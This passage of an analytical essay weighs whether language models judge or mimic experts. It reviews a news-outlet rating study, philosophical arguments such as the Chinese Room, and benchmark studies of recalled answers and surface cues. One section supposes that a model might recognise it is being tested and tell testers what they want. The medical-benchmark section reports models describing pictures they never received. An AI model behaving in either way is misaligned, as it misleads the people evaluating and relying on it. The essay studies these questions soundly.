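2. Two agents fetched the outlet's homepage and up to two of its articles.
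3. Five agents each scored the outlet from 1 to 5 on one criterion and explained the score in writing.
4. A final agent read these assessments and called the outlet reliable or unreliable.

The human participants were 50 Italian-speaking adults with no training in assessing sources. They also chose and ranked five criteria. Each then browsed six Italian news sites, reading up to two articles on each, scored every site from 1 to 5 on the chosen criteria, and answered yes or no to the question "Is this website reliable?" The session took 15 to 20 minutes, so they can't have spent much more than three minutes per site on average.

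The volunteers rated 37 outlets between them, but the agents could load only 27. The comparison covers those 27 outlets and one model.

The volunteers were about as likely to trust an outlet NewsGuard rated unreliable as one it rated reliable. The agents identified every unreliable outlet but made mistakes on the reliable ones, and their overall accuracy was lower than the models' had been on the English sites. Of the outlets the volunteers rated reliable, the agents rated 77% unreliable.

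Loru and colleagues describe people and agents as agreeing strongly about unreliable outlets and diverging about reliable ones. A general tendency among the agents to answer "unreliable" could produce much of this pattern. If the agents had rejected 77% of outlets regardless of what the volunteers thought, they would have agreed with the volunteers on about 77% of the outlets the volunteers distrusted and disagreed on about 77% of those the volunteers trusted. The volunteers were also close to chance by NewsGuard's standard, so disagreeing with them is little evidence of error.

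The rankings of the criteria are more revealing. Nearly all the volunteers and agents put factual accuracy first. The agents consistently placed ownership transparency in their top three, whereas the volunteers rarely chose it and often put it last when they did. The volunteers cared more about manipulative language and professional writing. Their rankings also varied more than the agents' did, as we would expect when 50 different people answer a question and one model answers it many times.

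### From the results to "epistemia"

Loru and colleagues define epistemia as "the illusion of knowledge emerging when surface plausibility replaces verification". In the abstract they write only that models "may rely" on word associations instead of reasoning and explicit standards, but in the conclusion they drop the "may".

Their argument needs evidence that the models reach the experts' verdicts by a different process than the experts do. But the experts, NewsGuard's analysts, contributed only their verdicts. The researchers recorded the process only for untrained volunteers, whose verdicts didn't match the experts' at all.

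The paper's remarks about experts make the models look rather good. Professional fact-checkers investigate who is behind a website, and Loru and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' concern with ownership fits professional practice. They also write that untrained people often rely on surface cues and intuition. If we took the rankings at face value, we would conclude that the volunteers, rather than the models, were substituting plausibility for verification, because the volunteers gave more weight to polish and tone.

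Perhaps we shouldn't assume the rankings show how either group made its judgments. Both groups ranked the criteria before they assessed any outlet, so the rankings reflect what they considered important in general, and people's reports of their own reasons are not always accurate. The scores from 1 to 5 would have been closer to a record of how each group judged the outlets. Researchers could use them to check, separately for the volunteers and the agents, which criteria predicted the final yes or no.

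The paper's argument is weakest on factual accuracy, which volunteers and agents both ranked first. Loru and colleagues write that the volunteers' ranking "likely reflects deliberative reasoning", while the models' ranking seems to come from word associations picked up in training. They base the first reading on earlier research into how people detect fake news, and the second on their keyword and web-address tests. If the volunteers did deliberate about accuracy, it helped them very little. Using other evidence is fair, but the ranking can't add to it because it was the same in both groups.

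The setup also made verification nearly impossible. In the main test, the models had no tools, so they couldn't look anything up. The agents could read an outlet's own pages, but neither they nor the volunteers had a step for checking its claims elsewhere. We therefore can't learn from this whether a model that can verify a claim will do so.

In his Scientific American essay, Quattrociocchi calls epistemia a flaw in how people interpret models, because people take fluent language for truth. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* broadens it into a "structural situation" that produces a feeling of knowing without the work of judging. An illusion of knowledge requires a person who has it, and nobody in the news-rating study read a model's rating and came to believe it. Fluent ratings may well impress people too easily, but the study didn't measure this.

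*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026), a newer experiment, comes much closer to testing whether plausibility replaces verification. It showed six models a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as a company's customer retention rate, and varied how the dissenting source supported its estimate. Two versions described the same sensible method, but one gave valid statistics and the other gave impossible ones, such as a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400, when it should be about 3.5 to 4 points wide. Compared with giving no statistics, the impossible ones added about 74% as much influence as the valid ones did. A model that checked the numbers would have given the impossible ones no added influence.

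The models identified the impossible interval 95–100% of the time when Pradhan and Goley asked them to review the claim by itself. In the thread, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the interval in only 12–29% of cases, and often endorsed the source anyway.

This is decent but limited evidence for something like epistemia. In the marketing version of the task, the models rarely spotted the impossible statistic even on its own, so some of the overall effect may come from an inability to recognise the error rather than a failure to check for it. Irrelevant technical jargon hardly influenced the models in any version, so sounding scientific was not enough to sway them. Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a list of the exact checks to perform, and report that it produced only blanket scepticism. That seems too pessimistic about GPT-5.4. On a scale where 0 means siding with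 the other sources and 1 means adopting the dissenter's figure, the list reduced its reliance on impossible statistics by 0.22 and on valid ones by only 0.04. For three of the other models, the list didn't meaningfully reduce trust in the impossible statistics.

No people took part, so the experiment can't show that people would have done better. But it does count against Quattrociocchi's stronger claim that a model can't tell truth from plausibility, because the models could often tell an impossible statistic from a plausible one, even though they failed to use that ability when it mattered.

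### Gilestro's charge of a double standard

According to Gilestro's summary of the study by Loru and colleagues, the six models agreed with the experts 85–97% of the time, while the people performed at chance. Yet he says the researchers called the models' success an illusion of knowledge and described the people's failure as the use of "different and less consistent indicators". He concludes that they treat a machine's success as a defect and a human failure as just another method.

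This summary combines two separate experiments. The 85–97% figure covers only the outlets that NewsGuard rated unreliable in the sample of 2,286 English-language sites. The volunteers rated Italian sites, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wasn't one of the six models. None of the six rated the same outlets as the volunteers. The agents identified every unreliable outlet, but a rater that called every outlet unreliable would do the same.

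Gilestro's charge is partly right. It is a double standard to treat the same ranking of factual accuracy as deliberation in people but as word association in models, unless independent evidence supports the difference, and here that evidence is thin. But Gilestro overstates how favorably the researchers judge people. They report that the volunteers showed no meaningful alignment with NewsGuard, and they cite a large review which found that people, especially non-experts, tend to mistake true news for false.

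Gilestro also scores the paper on his diagnostic tests. He marks it as unfalsifiable and as appealing to a missing quality that nobody could observe, and by his rules either mark is enough to put an argument in the trap. That score is open to doubt, because the paper's main claim can be tested. It claims that the models relied on word associations instead of content and explicit standards, and researchers could check this by swapping the names on pages or deleting the corrections policies. Loru and colleagues didn't say what result would change their minds, but that is a weaker failing than holding a view that no result could change.

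He also accuses the paper of moving the goalposts. That charge is true only if the researchers, or the people they speak for, once accepted agreement with NewsGuard as proof of judgment, and he gives no evidence that they did.

### How the study changed in the retelling

Later accounts of the study credit the human participants with more careful reasoning than the paper supports. Quattrociocchi's Scientific American essay describes an experiment in which 50 people and six models rated news sources and justified their ratings. In the paper, the 50 people ranked criteria, gave scores from 1 to 5 and answered yes or no. They didn't write justifications, and they weren't compared with the six models.

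The essay also reports that the models' justifications reflected patterns in language, whereas people considered external facts, prior events and experience. Quattrociocchi first says that past research found people use these factors when they read questionable headlines. A paragraph later, he attributes them to the humans in the comparison. He adds that the models often reached conclusions similar to the human participants', but the close match in the paper was with NewsGuard, and the agents rejected 77% of the outlets that the participants trusted.

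Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus go further in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They write that when the evidence about a controversial source was mixed, people often "withheld firm judgments" and cited uncertainty, a lack of corroboration or the consequences of a mistake. They write that models gave confident verdicts even when the input explicitly signalled uncertainty. They cite the paper by Loru and colleagues for this.

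The paper doesn't support Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim about how people behave. The volunteers had to answer yes or no, with no way to abstain or cite a reason. Their scores from 1 to 5 measured things like how clearly a site named its owner, not how confident the volunteers felt. The models also had to choose between two labels, so their firm verdicts may reflect the format. The published prompts for the models and agents don't flag any evidence as uncertain either.

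The difference matters because the original argument lacked evidence that people weigh a source well while models merely produce a verdict, and the claim supplies that evidence.

Sapienza University's October 2025 press release, *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, also misdescribes the study. It says that models and people, including experts, judged hundreds of news sites, but each volunteer judged six, and NewsGuard had produced its ratings separately. But its report that people used rhetorical, stylistic and emotional criteria fits the paper. Scientific American told its readers nearly the opposite about the same 50 people.

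Researchers could find out which account is right by repeating the task with a "can't tell" option, a box for reasons, and some professional raters among the participants.

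## Arguments from what a language model is

With better controls, the experiments on news ratings could have supported either side. But some critics argue that what a language model is, or how its developers made it, already rules out understanding or judgment. If they are right, it makes no difference how many outlets a model rates correctly. The two best-known arguments of this kind date from 1980 and 1981, long before computers could hold much of a conversation.

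### The Chinese Room

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man in a restaurant gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate it, a program could answer that he didn't, even though the story doesn't include that detail. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understood the story. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argued that it understood nothing, and that no program could understand anything merely by running.

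Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a large supply of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols. The rules tell him which symbols to pass back, and he recognises them only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside regard the incoming symbols as stories and questions, and his own as answers. If the rules are good enough, nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. The argument is then short:

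1. By following the rules, Searle does everything that a computer running the program does.
2. Searle doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
3. So running the program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one component, and the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, he argues, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

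Searle infers too quickly that because he doesn't understand Chinese, no system that is part of him can. Suppose he had memorised a chess program's instructions and carried them out without knowing what they were for. He could beat a grandmaster by post while sincerely denying that he could play chess, and his denial would not be evidence of how well the procedure played. People who think understanding resembles chess in this respect will say that the memorised system understands Chinese, while those who think understanding requires being aware that one understands will side with Searle. His answer therefore comes close to begging the question, which is what he accuses the systems reply of doing.

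Searle accepts that machines can think, since he counts the brain as a machine. He calls it an empirical question whether other materials could produce understanding, though he doesn't explain how anyone would find out. But he claims that a program alone can't produce it, and he defends this against every improvement his critics suggest. If they put the computer in a robot with a camera, he replies that the camera only supplies more symbols. If the program simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain, he imagines a man doing the same job with water pipes and valves, and finds no understanding there either. So neither a model's answers nor any discovery about its internal structure could persuade him that it understands.

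But Searle's Chinese room argument is about understanding, which is different from judgment in the sense of weighing reasons. Suppose the rules in the room were for rating newspapers. They might have the man inside find the symbols that state a corrections policy, compare them with the symbols that name the owner, and change his answer if either set changed. The room would then be weighing evidence in a fairly ordinary sense, even if the man had never heard of newspapers. So even if Searle is right about understanding, it would still take an experiment to find out whether a model rates news outlets this way.

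### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues against the view that replying sensibly to whatever people say is enough to make a system intelligent. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagines programmers who list all the conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps in the style of his Aunt Bertha, and store the list in a machine. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the questioner responds, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

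The machine would always reply sensibly, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block concludes that behaviour alone can't guarantee intelligence, because it also matters how a system produces it.

This is convincing, and narrower than it may sound. Block rules out only certain ways of producing behaviour, such as looking up the replies, and doesn't require an intelligent system to work as people do. He would count Martians as intelligent even if they reasoned quite differently, and he says a machine with its own mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own.

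The usual response is that nobody could build Block's machine. If the questioner had only 1,000 sentences to choose from at each turn, thirty turns would allow 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, different conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Gilestro makes a related point about real models. Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text takes up 4,000 to 15,000 gigabytes by a conservative estimate. The model can't have stored all that text, let alone a reply to every possible conversation, so it must have a more compact way of producing its answers. But Gilestro acknowledges that a model can still memorise particular passages or test questions, and that a program that compresses files doesn't understand them.

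Block claimed only that the machine could exist in principle, so its impossible size doesn't refute him, but it does make the machine a poor description of ChatGPT. A closer comparison is his chess example, in which a man called Jones plays two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. Jones seems to play brilliantly against both, but the games are no evidence that he is good at chess. A model that repeated NewsGuard's published ratings would be doing the same thing, and would need to memorise only a few thousand verdicts, not 10⁹⁰ conversations. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given model does this.

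One commenter in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, turned Block's point into a claim about evidence. We infer that people are intelligent because this best explains how they behave, and the best explanation depends on what else we know. A glance is normally enough to recognise fruit in a grocery store, but not once you learn that many people have been working hard on convincing fakes. Engineers built language models to produce humanlike text, so the same text is weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from a model than from a person.

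That seems right, but a shopper worried about fakes can still bite into the apple, and the commenter's argument doesn't rule out researchers checking a model in a similar way.

### Parrots and next-word predictors

The most popular slogan for the sceptical view, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. "Stochastic" means governed by probabilities. A stochastic parrot strings words together according to how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning". Gilestro thinks this describes the early models BERT and GPT-2 reasonably well, and objects mainly to people who still apply it to their successors.

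Bender and colleagues based their view partly on how models learn. They argued that because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener", the resulting text can't come from an intention to communicate or from any idea of what the reader is thinking, and that readers supply any meaning they find in it.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, question both steps of this argument. A model that has only read text may still have learned to represent what writers intend, because that would help it predict what they write next. Post-training gives it a further reason to do so, since it rewards answers that people prefer. And even if models had never learned this, cognitive scientists don't yet know enough about understanding to say confidently which kinds of history it requires. (Two of the four philosophers, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street,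 work at Google, which sells language models.)

The argument that a model "only predicts the next word" starts from the training objective:

1. The fact that a model learned to predict the next word explains everything it writes.
2. We shouldn't credit a system with judgment if we can explain what it does without judgment.
3. So we shouldn't credit a language model with judgment.

The first premise isn't quite true of current chatbots, because reinforcement learning also rewards them for answers that score well. But the argument has a problem even when applied to a model trained only to predict. As Grzankowski and colleagues point out, an explanation in terms of prediction makes judgment superfluous only if the two explanations compete, and often they don't. A network can predict what follows "2 + 2 =" by adding, and the last word of "Socrates is a man, all men are mortal, therefore Socrates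 is" by drawing an inference. It might instead memorise both phrases, but it might also learn to add and draw inferences because this improves its predictions on many other texts. The training objective rewards accurate predictions without determining what the network computes to make them. Some networks have developed internal representations of things their training text never stated, such as the positions of pieces on a game board.

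Grzankowski and colleagues also complain that the next-word explanation fits any result. To test whether children can track other people's beliefs, psychologists tell them a story in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is out of the room, then ask where Sally will look for it. A model given this test is predicting the next word whether it answers correctly or not. The claim that the model can work out what people believe could more easily be proved wrong, because the model should then solve other puzzles of the same kind.

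A critic might respond that the next-word explanation does predict something, that the model will fail when small details of the story change. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this prediction comes from another hypothesis, that the model is matching surface patterns. Learning to predict the next word is compatible with both surface matching and a general ability to track beliefs.

*The Mimicry Trap in AI Evaluation* is mostly right, but it goes a little too far when it compares the next-word explanation to saying that all human behaviour is matter in motion, which explains everything afterwards and predicts nothing. The next-word explanation does make a testable prediction. If a network was trained to predict what people usually write, we might expect it to make more mistakes when the correct answer is an unusual string of words than when it is a familiar one, even if the two problems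 are equally hard. The result would show where models tend to go wrong, but it couldn't show that a correct answer involved no reasoning.

A model trained on millions of descriptions of pain would describe pain convincingly whether or not it felt any, and Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this weakens such descriptions as evidence of consciousness. But when a model rates a website that nobody has written about, it can't simply repeat what people say about it. It has to work from something on the page, although that might only be a surface cue.

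### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes AI as "agency without intelligence": software can act successfully while understanding nothing. Gilestro reconstructs his argument as follows:

1. Intelligence requires the processing of meanings.
2. Language models process the formal structure of texts and not their meaning.
3. So language models lack intelligence, however sophisticated their behaviour.

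Gilestro objects that nothing a model does could count against this conclusion. If a model explains a joke well, Floridi can reply that it has only processed the joke's structure well, and that anyone who finds meaning in the explanation is experiencing "semantic pareidolia", his term for a mistake like seeing a face in a cloud. Gilestro therefore thinks the argument works as a tautology, because its definitions guarantee the conclusion. He promises to withdraw the charge if Floridi or a defender can support the second premise with a test that a model could pass or fail.

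"Tautology" is too strong a word. The conclusion follows from the premises, as it does in any valid argument, but the second premise is a claim about what goes on inside certain machines, not a truth by definition. Its first half, that models process formal structure, is true of every computer program. The disputed half is "and not their meaning". Gilestro is right that Floridi can't establish that half just by pointing out that models learn from statistics, because a system might learn from statistics to keep track of what words refer to.

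Gilestro also accuses Floridi of changing his criteria. He reports that in 2023 Floridi cited the models' brittleness, their failures at simple mathematics and their inability to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging messages with both. Models have since overcome several of these weaknesses, and Floridi hasn't changed his verdict. This accusation is in tension with the charge of tautology. If failures at mathematics supported Floridi's view in 2023, then successes should count against it now, and the view was at least partly testable. It may have started with some evidence, lost much of it, and come to depend on a notion of meaning that nobody has turned into a test.

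If an argument in a 2013 paper by the philosopher Edward Feser succeeds, Floridi's second premise is true of every possible machine. Feser draws on the work of James Ross and Saul Kripke. Kripke had invented an operation called "quus", which gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If a machine has handled only numbers below 57, its answers fit both operations. Testing it on larger numbers would rule out quus, but some other strange operation would always fit every answer so far. Inspecting the circuits doesn't help, in Feser's view, because the same circuit could be a working quus machine or an adding machine that breaks down at 57. He concludes that physical facts never settle which operation a machine performs. He thinks a person who adds is definitely adding, so this kind of thought can't be a purely physical process.

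Few scientists would agree with him about this. Anyone who believes that brains do our thinking must suppose that something about a brain makes it add rather than quadd, and would need a further argument to show that a computer couldn't have the same property.

### The seven fault lines

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the physicist Matjaž Perc make a more detailed case in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They start by describing text generation as a random walk on a graph. Each step leads to a new token *w* with probability P(*w* | *c*), where *c* is the text so far. In their view, an apparent conclusion is just the end of a path, and nothing inside the model separates true continuations from false ones.

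The description is accurate, but it doesn't support the conclusion. A program that multiplies two numbers and prints the answer one digit at a time takes the same sort of walk, except that P(*w* | *c*) is 1 for the correct next digit and 0 for every other. That doesn't imply that the program can't multiply. The description leaves out how a system calculates the probabilities, which is what matters.

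They also divide human judgment into seven stages, from taking in a situation to reaching a verdict, and claim that people and models differ at each one.

| Fault line | The claimed difference | Failure to look for in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | People start from perception and social contact, models from text | Missing sarcasm or a veiled threat |
| Parsing | People pick out objects and intentions, while software cuts text into tokens | Misreading a word cut in an odd place |
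| Experience | People use memories and an early grasp of objects and minds, models use word associations | Accepting physically impossible events |
| Motivation | Emotions and goals guide people but not models | None that clearly follows |
| Causality | People reason about causes, models rely on correlations | Errors about unfamiliar or hypothetical causes |
| Metacognition | People notice their own uncertainty and can withhold judgment, models can't | Confident inventions |
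| Value | People have something at stake in their judgments, models don't | None |

Five of these differences come with failures that other researchers can look for, which is more than Searle or Floridi offers. But some of the examples are poor. To illustrate the parsing fault, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc mention that software may cut "therapist" into "the" and "rapist". This does little harm, as readers can check by asking any chatbot what a therapist does. A better example is the trouble that models used to have counting the r's in "strawberry". But as Grzankowski and colleagues remark, this is more like a limit of perception than of thought. The model may receive the chunks "str", "aw" and "berry" instead of individual letters. That is not a reason to question its judgment, just as needing glasses to read small print is not a reason to question an editor's.

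It can also be unclear whether a failure comes from a lack of grounding or from something easier to fix. In the Leiter Reports discussion, a commenter cited the statistician Gary Smith, who had asked models to draw a possum and label its body parts. The drawings were good, but the label "ear" might point to a foot. The commenter blamed the models' lack of experience outside text. Another participant suspected that developers had trained the image components separately and added them later, and expected models to do well on this test within one to three years. If they do, without ever having had bodies, the argument that models lack grounding will lose one of its more vivid examples.

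On metacognition, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc rely on the fact that a model must always produce an output, but that output can be "I don't know". They reply that such phrases are only language and don't reflect any internal measure of confidence. This can also be tested. If a model says it is unsure mostly about the questions it would get wrong, its stated doubts help predict its errors. Gilestro cites a 2022 study in which models estimated fairly well how likely their own answers were to be correct, so the flat claim that models can't track their own reliability looks false.

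These failures apparently matter little to the overall thesis. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc write that epistemia "does not depend on error rates" and would persist in a perfectly accurate system. They also say that larger models and higher scores won't remove it, and they regard search tools and external memory as only partial remedies.

Yet the three researchers propose testing how models reach their verdicts, by checking whether a model requests missing information, changes its conclusion when a cause changes, still performs well when familiar correlations no longer hold, and declines to judge when it should. These are good tests, and considerably better than measuring agreement with experts again. But the researchers don't say whether they would accept that a model that passed them all was judging.

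### What judgment might add to a correct verdict

Suppose an analyst and a model both correctly rate an outlet as unreliable. In his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith describes what the model's verdict might still lack by distinguishing reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is calculation, the manipulation of representations, and computers are already extraordinarily good at it. Judgment also requires a commitment to the world that the representations are about, and a willingness to take responsibility for getting it right.

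Commitment to the world should show in behavior. An analyst who cares about the facts will notice when the labels "reliable" and "unreliable" don't fit, as with a satirical website, and will object to the form instead of choosing one. She will keep looking when the evidence conflicts, and withdraw a published rating that turns out to be wrong. A system that merely reckons would be more likely to apply whatever labels it received. Loru and colleagues gave their six models two labels and no way to look anything up, so the models had little chance to show this commitment even if they had it.

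Responsibility is harder to observe in a verdict. If the analyst wrongly condemns an honest newspaper, the newspaper can complain, her employer can demand a correction, and she may feel ashamed. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc write that a language model's errors "carry no internal repercussions". Greater accuracy wouldn't change this. It is a good reason to give a person the final say over a newspaper's rating, since somebody has to answer for mistakes, but a weaker reason to doubt that the model weighed the evidence. An anonymous reviewer who will never hear about an error can still assess a manuscript with care.

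Grzankowski and colleagues argue that we can reasonably attribute beliefs and knowledge to language models on undemanding accounts of those states. On one such account, a belief is an internal state that represents something as true and helps guide behaviour in the usual way. Their argument gives defenders of machine judgment only limited help, because they also say that consciousness, rational deliberation and moral agency may require much more, and judgment in Smith's sense seems to involve the last two. One could therefore accept their whole case and still hold that a model knows an outlet is unreliable without having judged it to be so.

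### Which arguments predict a failure

A critic who relies on one of these arguments may or may not be committed to expecting mistakes.

| Argument | Failure it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Room | None | A better account of understanding |
| Lookup table | Breakdown outside the stored cases, for any table small enough to build | Good answers to new cases |
| Next-word training | At most, more errors when the right answer is unusual wording | Equal accuracy on usual and unusual answers |
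| Surface matching | Errors when the cue and the criterion come apart | Correct verdicts in those cases |
| Floridi's thesis | None at present | Success on an agreed test of meaning, if there were one |
| Feser's argument | None | An account of how physical facts could settle what a machine is doing |
| Smith on commitment | Forcing cases into labels that don't fit | Objecting to bad labels and revising wrong verdicts |
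| Smith on responsibility | None | An AI system that could itself answer for its mistakes |

An argument can be good even if it predicts no failure. We know without an experiment that an actor who plays a doctor on television isn't a doctor, however good the diagnoses, because being a doctor partly means having the right training and licence. Searle's argument is openly of this type. It is about what understanding is, and philosophers can challenge it with counterexamples and rival accounts. Gilestro treats a conclusion that follows from what an entity is, regardless of what it does, as a sign of the mimicry trap. Taken literally, that rule would also condemn the argument about the actor.

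Mixing the two types of argument causes problems. A critic might cite a model's failure to count the letters in "strawberry" as evidence that models understand nothing, and then, when newer models count correctly, say that counting never mattered. If the critic's real reason is Searle's, the miscount was never evidence for it, since Searle would say the same about a program that counted perfectly.

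Facts about how a model learned can still lead to useful predictions if the critic says what the training left out. Another commenter on Leiter Reports wrote that, according to law professors who study the question, language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. The suggested explanation is that models learn from written decisions, while judges are often swayed by considerations they don't write down. A blog comment is weak evidence, but if the explanation is right, models and judges should disagree most in cases where the written law supports one outcome and judges usually choose the other.

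## Arguments from recalled answers, surface cues and recognised tests

A model can match experts without judging anything if their answers were in its training data, or if something in the question reveals the answer. It might also give the answers its testers want because it has detected that it is being tested. None of these explanations depends on a theory of meaning, and each predicts that the model will stop matching experts under particular conditions, which researchers can try to create.

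### Recalled answers

Test questions end up on the internet, often with answers and discussion, and then in the text that developers train models on. Because of this contamination, a high score is very weak evidence of how a model will do on new cases.

Developers can search their training text for the test questions, but an exact search misses paraphrases and translations, and outsiders usually can't search at all. Test makers can also keep questions private, as the makers of *Humanity's First Exam* did with 432 of their 544. The best control is usually time. If experts gave their verdicts after developers had finished collecting the training text, and the model can't search the web, it can't be repeating those verdicts. (New mathematical proofs are an extreme case, since nobody can recall a proof that doesn't exist yet.)

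In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) looked for signs that models were recalling answers to economics questions. They used panels run by the Clark Center, which regularly asks prominent academic economists whether they agree with propositions about subjects such as trade and taxation. Their data cover 885 propositions published from 2011 to January 2026, with 45,983 responses from 179 economists. Fifteen models answered the same propositions on the same five-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and Gürdal and Torul measured how often each model gave the panel's most common answer.

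The best model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, gave the panel's most common answer 64.6% of the time, and the worst, Grok 4.1, 45.2%. The economists gave that answer 52.4% of the time, so 13 of the 15 models matched it more often than the average panel member did. A program that always answered "agree" would match about 41% of the economists' individual votes, and probably more of the most common answers, which makes the models' scores less impressive. However, some of the models' misses were only about how strongly to agree. The economists chose "strongly agree" in 13.1% of cases and the models in 0.1%, so the models could hardly ever match a panel whose most common answer was "strongly agree".

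The models' agreement with the panel declined on propositions published after 2019, which could be a sign of recall, since newer questions have had less time to accumulate discussion. But the trend was weak, and it shrank by about 74% and was no longer distinguishable from zero when Gürdal and Torul controlled for how divided and uncertain the economists were about each proposition. They conclude that models do badly on contested questions, not recent ones. They also infer that the models depend on a clear consensus in their training text, and that the models' apparent expertise is often an illusion.

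The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow. Suppose 80% of a panel agrees with a proposition. An economist picked at random from the panel will give the most common answer 80% of the time. If only 40% agree, while 35% are uncertain and 25% disagree, the figure falls to 40%, although nobody has copied anything. Even a good judge will tend to match the most common answer less often when fewer panellists give it. Contested questions may also be harder. Copying and difficulty both predict the pattern, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

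A more informative comparison would measure how much a single economist's agreement with the most common answer drops on the same contested questions, excluding that economist's vote when finding the most common answer. If the models' agreement dropped much more, the difference would need explaining. An even better test would use contested propositions that later evidence has settled, because a model could then be right where most of the panel was wrong, which it could not do by copying the majority.

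The models' agreement with one another is better evidence that they share a source. Two models gave the same answer 69.4% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for two economists. On the third of propositions that most divided the economists, the figures were 61.0% and 31.2%. Fifteen people working independently would be unlikely to agree this often on questions that split their profession. But a shared source does not rule out understanding, since students who learn from the same textbook also give similar answers, and some of them understand it.

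Gürdal and Torul also tested recall more directly, using models' training cutoffs, the dates on which their training text ended. They chose two older models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, because the panel had published several years of propositions since their cutoffs. For each model, they looked at propositions from the year and a half on either side of the cutoff and estimated whether the model's error jumped at that date. Gemini's error rose by 0.213 points on the five-point scale, equivalent to moving one step further from the panel on about one proposition in five. Claude's fell by 0.053 points, indistinguishable from no change.

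The jump for Gemini would be fairly surprising if nothing had changed at the cutoff (p = 0.028), though testing two models roughly doubles the chance of finding one such jump by luck. The jump also has two possible causes, because after the cutoff a model lacks both the economists' published views and information about everything else that happened in the world. An economist back from a year on a desert island would do worse on questions about last month's tariffs, but that wouldn't mean she had copied her earlier answers. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving the model a short factual briefing with each new proposition. If the jump disappeared, missing facts had caused it.

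Claude's steady error is evidence against recall, since a model that depended on published verdicts should have got worse without them. The evidence isn't strong, because the panel published only about 60 propositions a year and a moderate jump in error could have gone unnoticed. Gürdal and Torul similarly warn that failing to find a jump doesn't show that Claude generalises. Neither result is very informative about the models people use now.

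### Altered and incomplete questions

Surface cues are harder to rule out than recall, because a new case can still contain a familiar cue. Researchers usually look for these cues by altering a question. If they remove something a competent judge needs, the score should fall to chance, and if they change something irrelevant, the answer should stay the same.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025) made both kinds of change to medical questions. They tested six models on multiple-choice questions that pair a short description of a patient with a scan or photograph. Without the pictures, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on a set from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on a set from the medical journal *JAMA*. The model could evidently answer many of these questions from the text alone, much as the models in the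 news study could rate an outlet from its web address.

That might just mean the text contained enough information. The researchers therefore picked out 175 questions from the first set that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. They then altered the answer options as well, putting them in a new order or replacing the wrong ones with options taken from unrelated questions. GPT-5 scored as follows:

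| Answer options | With the picture | Without the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| In a new order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| All four wrong options replaced | 90.9% | 20.0% |

Guessing at random among five options would give 20%, so without the picture GPT-5 was getting help from something in the original questions. If we assume that the model either read the picture correctly or answered as it did without pictures, its ordinary score implies that it read the picture correctly on about 46% of the questions. The estimate would be 58% if we assumed that it otherwise guessed at random.

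In the last row of the table, the question and the correct answer were both still there, but GPT-5 could no longer find the answer without the picture. This suggests that it had probably been using the wrong options as a cue too, and not just noticing that the correct one sounded like a likely diagnosis. Examiners choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, so a test-taker can sometimes find the right one by asking which option has most in common with the others. Recall is also possible, since some of these questions asked little more than "What is the diagnosis?" and a model might have recognised an old question by its list of options. New questions by the same examiners would help to decide between these explanations, because a model could still exploit the examiners' habits but couldn't have memorised the lists of options.

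Gu and colleagues see the above-chance scores as shortcut-taking. But the prompts asked only for the chosen option, so an educated guess was a sensible response. A doctor who had to pick an option might well score above 20% too. GPT-4o mostly refused to answer without the picture and scored 3.4%, though the researchers note that refusing may have been more appropriate. More worryingly, when asked to explain their answers, some models described features of a picture they had never received.

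In one test, Gu and colleagues replaced the picture in each of 40 questions with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers infer that the models rely on learned associations between pictures and answers instead of interpreting the evidence.

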